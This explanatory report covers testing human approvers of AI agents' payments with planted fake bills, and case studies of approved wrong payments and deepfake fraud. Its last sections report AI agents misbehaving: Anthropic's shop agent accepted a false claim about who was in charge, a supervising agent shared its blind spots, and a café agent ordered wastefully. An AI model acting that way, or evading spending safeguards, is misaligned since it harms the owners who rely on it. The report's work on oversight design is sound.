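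Another objection is that screeners rarely see a threat the software didn't plant, so once it reveals that it planted none in a bag, they may assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests. The airport's data also left out false alarms, so a screener who suspected nearly every bag would have scored very well.

The tests also depend on the people who run them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that almost 14 percent of US airports reported no planted-image results in fiscal year 2013. Some had switched the feature off for long periods because it did not work with new X-ray machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had no process for checking that every airport had sent its data. TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

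GAO also described a problem with the TSA's covert tests, which local staff usually ran. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at one small airport said they struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognize.

### How to plant bills in a payment queue

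A payment system could test an owner in much the same way, by planting fake bills. Someone else would have to write them, because a sole owner would recognize their own. An outside accountant could do it, or the software company could do it for all its customers. The company would have an interest in making the fakes easy to catch, since a high score makes its product look safe, so an accountant's bills may be a fairer test.

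The accountant could copy a genuine old bill, change one detail, such as the account number, price or invoice number, and record the error. The software would then add the bill to the queue at a random time, with the kind of reason it gives for any other flag. If planted bills always arrive on Monday or lack an attachment, the owner will soon learn to spot them that way. The errors should also vary, because practice on one kind may not help with another.

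The software must make it impossible to pay a planted bill, even if the owner approves it. The safest design is to keep the bill out of the payment program, so that the approve button only records an answer. As a second safeguard, the program that releases money could block any bill on a list of planted bills, and the bills could carry account numbers that cannot receive money. These safeguards should be outside the AI agent's control, in case it tries to pay the bill some other way. The software also has to keep planted bills out of the books, or the firm will seem to owe money that it doesn't.

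As soon as the owner answers, the software should reveal the test and show the error. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets without feedback improved people's detection of only the more common kind of target. With feedback, people also got better at finding the less common kind. If the owner decides to call the supplier, the software should count that as a catch and reveal the test before the call, so nobody phones a supplier about an invoice it never sent.

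The accountant may want to alter a copy of a current bill instead of an old one. If so, the genuine bill has to go back into the queue for a separate decision, just as the screener examines the bag a second time.

The accountant could also send planted bills through the whole system from the start, which would test the detector as well as the owner. Suppose the detector flags 48 of 60 planted bills and the owner catches 36 of those. The detector has then flagged 80 percent of the planted bills, the owner has caught 75 percent of the flagged ones, and together they have stopped 60 percent of the total. Random checks of unflagged payments would take far longer to find that many errors. But the result applies only to the kinds of error the accountant thought of, and the safeguards on release would have to stop payment of the 12 bills the detector missed.

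### What a few planted bills can show

Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener for a moderately reliable score, as long as screeners miss more than 10 percent of them. Scores are reliable when most of the variation in them reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. The threshold for moderate reliability, 0.7, is good enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when nearly everyone scored well.

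Screeners see hundreds of planted images every six months. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, the example firm's owner would see about 19 planted bills a year and would need more than five years to reach 100. Planting five a month would reach 100 in 20 months and add about 25 minutes of work each month. Planting 13 a month, enough to raise the share of bad bills in the queue to 25 percent, would take about eight months.

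A sole owner has nobody to be ranked against, so it is more useful to know how far the measured catch rate could be from the true one. The table assumes five planted bills a month and an owner who catches 80 percent of them. The last column shows the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result.

| Time | Planted bills | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
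|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 4 months | 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 1 year | 60 | 48 | 68% to 89% |
| 20 months | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

After a month, the owner knows almost nothing. After four months, the owner still can't tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one, but can rule out a very bad one. An owner who was as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were early in their sessions would catch only three or four of the 20 planted bills. Such inattention is the failure an owner has most reason to worry about, so even a small number of planted bills is useful.

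The results are much less useful for tracking small changes. If the owner catches 16 of 20 in the spring and 13 of 20 in the fall, the difference could easily be chance. A software company could pool many customers' results to see whether a new approval screen raises the catch rate, or whether owners get worse in their second year.

### Time per decision and other measures

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend using planted errors to test people who oversee AI agents. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government in August, and it is a risk management framework, not an experiment. It advises organizations to put known-bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. For old cases where nobody knows the right answer, it advises having someone work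 out the answer with plenty of time, then comparing it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

They also recommend tracking how long each decision takes, how often reviewers override the system, how many items they approve per hour, and how long items wait. An owner's software could record all of these at almost no cost, but each figure has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

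| What the record shows | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves nearly every flag | The owner isn't reading them | Nearly every flag is harmless |
| Decisions take less time than before | The owner is skimming | The owner has learned what to check |
| Flags wait longer for an answer | The owner has too many to review | The owner is waiting for suppliers to reply |
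| The owner catches fewer planted bills | The owner is paying less attention | The new planted bills are harder, or there are too few to tell |

In the four-month airport study, screeners took less time per bag as a session went on, whatever the flow of bags, but their catch rate fell only when the flow was heavy. Faster decisions are therefore a reason to check whether the owner still catches the planted bills, but they aren't evidence of a problem by themselves. Very short times are stronger evidence, because an owner who approves a change of bank details in two seconds can't have called the supplier.

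Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong. They suggest setting a maximum number of reviews per person. If flags exceed that limit, they say, the organization should slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. A sole owner usually can't add a reviewer, but the software could hold back bills that aren't due for another week and show the owner the urgent ones first.

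They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills to judge the system's work. An owner could handle a few ordinary bills from start to finish each month without seeing the agent's recommendation. That would keep the owner familiar with normal prices and suppliers' usual account details, which are hard to learn from flagged bills alone.

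## Wrong payments that people approved

A catch rate does little to explain why reviewers miss wrong payments. Case reports of wrong payments that people approved can supply some of the reasons. They can't show how often approval fails, because they cover only failures, and the false invoices that clerks refuse rarely become public.

Each case can also test three of the triggers already discussed: an amount limit, a new-payee rule and a changed-detail rule. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* suggests people may end up handling only the kinds of payment these rules flag.

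### Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan, which was not due until 2023.

The trial court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), explains how this happened. Some lenders were moving to a new loan, and the easiest way to pay the interest through Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as a full repayment. Staff then had to direct the principal, the sum borrowed, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. Under the manual, they had to enter that account in three fields, labeled "principal," "front" and "fund," but they entered it only in "principal."

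Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. A contractor's employee in India entered it, a colleague checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it. All three believed that the "principal" field was enough.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning did not give an amount, and the interest was supposed to go out anyway. A screen showing the outgoing total next to the expected $7.8 million would have given the approvers a much better chance of noticing the error.

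The case also shows why extra approvers can add less protection than they seem to. Suppose each of three people misses one wrong payment in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one wrong payment in 125. But if they share a mistaken belief about how the software works, all three will miss about one in five, the same as one person reviewing alone.

Citibank staff found the error the next day while reviewing the previous day's transactions. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court ruled for them because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), one reason was that the lenders should have recognized the mistake from numerous "red flags". The bank got its money back more than two years after the payment.

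### $81 trillion instead of $280

Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, made a far larger mistake in April 2024, though no money left the bank. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report, traces it to four payments totaling $280 for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. In mid-March, a screen for possible sanctions violations had blocked the payments.

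The bank quickly cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen. The amount field there already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the transaction at the start of the next business day.

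A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the credit 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later.

Unlike the Revlon approvers, the official who checked this payment could have refused it without knowing how the software worked. The correct amount was $280, but the amount entered was larger than the bank's total assets. The newspaper does not explain why the official missed the error. People who check long runs of correct entries may stop reading the amounts, as the experiments on rare targets would suggest, but that is a guess.

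The error began when the sanctions screen raised a false alarm, and clearing it moved a harmless payment from its normal route to a manual one. An owner's software could create the same risk if approving a flagged bill meant typing the payment in again. Releasing the original payment unchanged would be safer.

Another Citigroup employee nearly moved about $6 billion that same month by pasting an account number into the field for the dollar amount. The bank detected the error on the next business day (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). In all three Citi cases, someone found the error soon after the payment by looking at balances or completed transactions. An owner who checks the bank balance every morning might also notice a mistake that looked fine on the approval screen. That is soon enough for an internal transfer but may be too late for a wire.

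Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the year before. These counts don't give an error rate, because the bank has not published how many payments of that size its staff approved correctly. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can properly compare Citigroup's record with its rivals'.

Citigroup has since automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit and set up a companywide tool to help vet large, unusual payments. These changes moved the bank closer to exception review after its human checks failed.

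### A video call with the chief financial officer

The Citi employees made mistakes with genuine payments, but in January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, authorized payments that a criminal had invented.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes the fraud without naming the firm. A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer in Britain emailed the employee and invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. The fraudster had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so the employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by text message.

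The employee had at first suspected a phishing email, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. He put his doubts aside after the call because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized. He then sent about HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

He was right to be suspicious at first, but the fraudster supplied the check that reassured him. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company itself (Fortune, 2024). All 15 transfers had gone out by the time the police heard about it on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The information he needed was not on the approval screen or in the call, but he could have got it at any time by contacting head office in a way the fraudster did not control.

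Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head or answer questions. Either test would probably have exposed a recording. A live imitation might pass both, so calling back on a number already on file is better protection.

Fraud of this kind was still rare. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police had received three cases involving deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). In the third, an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes on a call with a fake chief financial officer and was told to send almost HK$4 million to a local account.

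### Fake invoices that passed every approval

Most impersonators use email. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive, sometimes from that person's real account, and asks for a payment or a change of bank details. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) covers 465 treasury staff, who manage their organizations' cash. It found that 76 percent of their organizations experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025, and 74 percent experienced business email compromise.

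These are percentages of organizations, not payments. A company that deleted one fraudulent email and correctly paid 100,000 invoices would be included in the 76 percent. An owner therefore can't use the figure as the chance that a given bill is wrong.

In 2025, 67 percent of organizations with revenue under $1 billion experienced attempted or actual fraud, and 48 percent of those lost money, at least temporarily, so about a third of organizations in this group had a loss. Few of them resemble a restaurant, though, because only 7 percent of all respondents worked for organizations with revenue under $50 million.

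One respondent reported that a scammer took over an important supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps." The scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and someone entered the new details before the treasury staff could confirm them. Each approver saw an invoice from a known supplier's real address, and nothing in it would have given them a reason to refuse.

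In the other, someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable staff called the number in the email to confirm them. The company was lucky twice. Its system failed to record the new details properly, so the money went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. The staff spoke to the real client only after that.

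Respondents rated calling a known contact on a number from official records as their best defense against such emails.

| Control | Organizations that use it | Rated "very effective" | Rated "somewhat effective" or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| Policies to verify changes to invoices, bank deposits and contact details | 96% | 58% | 9% |
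| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% | 15% |

The ratings are opinions from people who help run these controls, not measured catch rates. But their order makes sense, because a senior manager who reads the same forged invoice learns little that the clerk didn't already know.

### AI agents with money to spend

Reports of AI agents spending money badly mostly come from experiments, and the sums are small. Anthropic's office shop is one of the best-documented experiments. In its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It had no way to pay, so it had to ask a person before each purchase.

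It could still lose money in other ways. To stop it from giving too much away, Anthropic added a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The manager refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Like the three people at Citibank, they were poor checks on each other. An owner who has one AI agent approve another's payments should at least run the approving agent on a different model and give it different information.

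People caught some of the agents' worst plans. When an engineer proposed setting a price now for onions in January, both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures, and the manager agent canceled the plan. The contract was worth $260, so an amount limit would probably have let it through. An owner asked to approve it might not have known about the law either.

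Claudius also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a colleague had become the business's actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to step in. If anyone can mislead an agent about who is in charge, the agent should not decide whose approval counts. This is a good reason to make approvers sign in to a separate system.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But an AI-run café in Stockholm was still buying badly in spring 2026. Its operator, Andon Labs, which was also Anthropic's partner in the shop, says its businesses have no human "decision-makers," according to Fortune (2026). Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, managed the inventory. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees.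 Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

The baristas noticed the purchases because they had to find room for them. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the news agency AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit," according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* The staff displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see.

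Invoice matching would not have helped, because the order, the delivery and the bill for 120 eggs would all agree. If an agent both places orders and pays for them, the business needs a separate check on the orders.

Even a careful review of the bill may come too late when a service charges by use. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a chief executive whose agent wasted $1,000 in tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for computing. By the time such a bill arrives, the business probably owes the money, so a spending cap is more useful than an approval step.

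An agent can also propose a wrong payment while trying to correct an error. Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* describes how Choi had an AI assistant watch her company's course revenue. The assistant mistook one customer's legitimate purchases for duplicates and recommended thousands of dollars in refunds. Choi had given it read-only access, so it could not issue them itself. Approval works well in a case like this, where the person reviewing a recommendation based only on a pattern knows the customer.

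### Which rules would have flagged these payments

The table applies the three rules to five of the cases. Some entries are judgments, because the reports don't list the firms' earlier payees.

| Case | Amount limit | New-payee rule | Changed-detail rule | Could the approver have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon | Yes | No | No | Yes, from the manual |
| $81 trillion credit | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes, from the amount |
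| Arup | Probably | Probably, for the first transfer to each account | No | Only by contacting head office |
| Supplier's stolen mailbox | Only for a large invoice | No | Yes | Only by calling the supplier |
| Café's ten orders | No | At most for the first order | No | Yes, from the earlier orders |

An amount limit would have flagged both Citi payments, but people had already approved them. Software could have helped more by comparing the outgoing sum with a figure from another record, such as the interest due or the original $280 instruction, and blocking the payment if the two didn't match.

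At Arup, a new-payee rule would have flagged at most five of the 15 transfers, since an account stops being new after the first payment. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so roughly HK$130 million could have gone out unflagged. The employee who had been on the call would presumably have approved any flagged payments sent to him. The rule would have protected the firm only if it sent the flags to someone else or required a call to head office before the first payment. A sole owner has nobody else to send them to, so the call is the practical choice.

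The stolen mailbox is the clearest case for a rule that holds changes to a supplier's payment details for review. Such a rule adds little work because suppliers rarely change banks. It has to hold the change itself as well as the next payment. At the respondent's company, someone had entered the new account before anyone confirmed it, and after that each fake invoice would have matched the supplier's record.

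None of the three rules applies to the café's orders, because they were small, went to a familiar supplier and involved no new bank details. A weekly limit on the number of orders per supplier would have stopped most of them, as would a rule that combined orders placed within a day or two.
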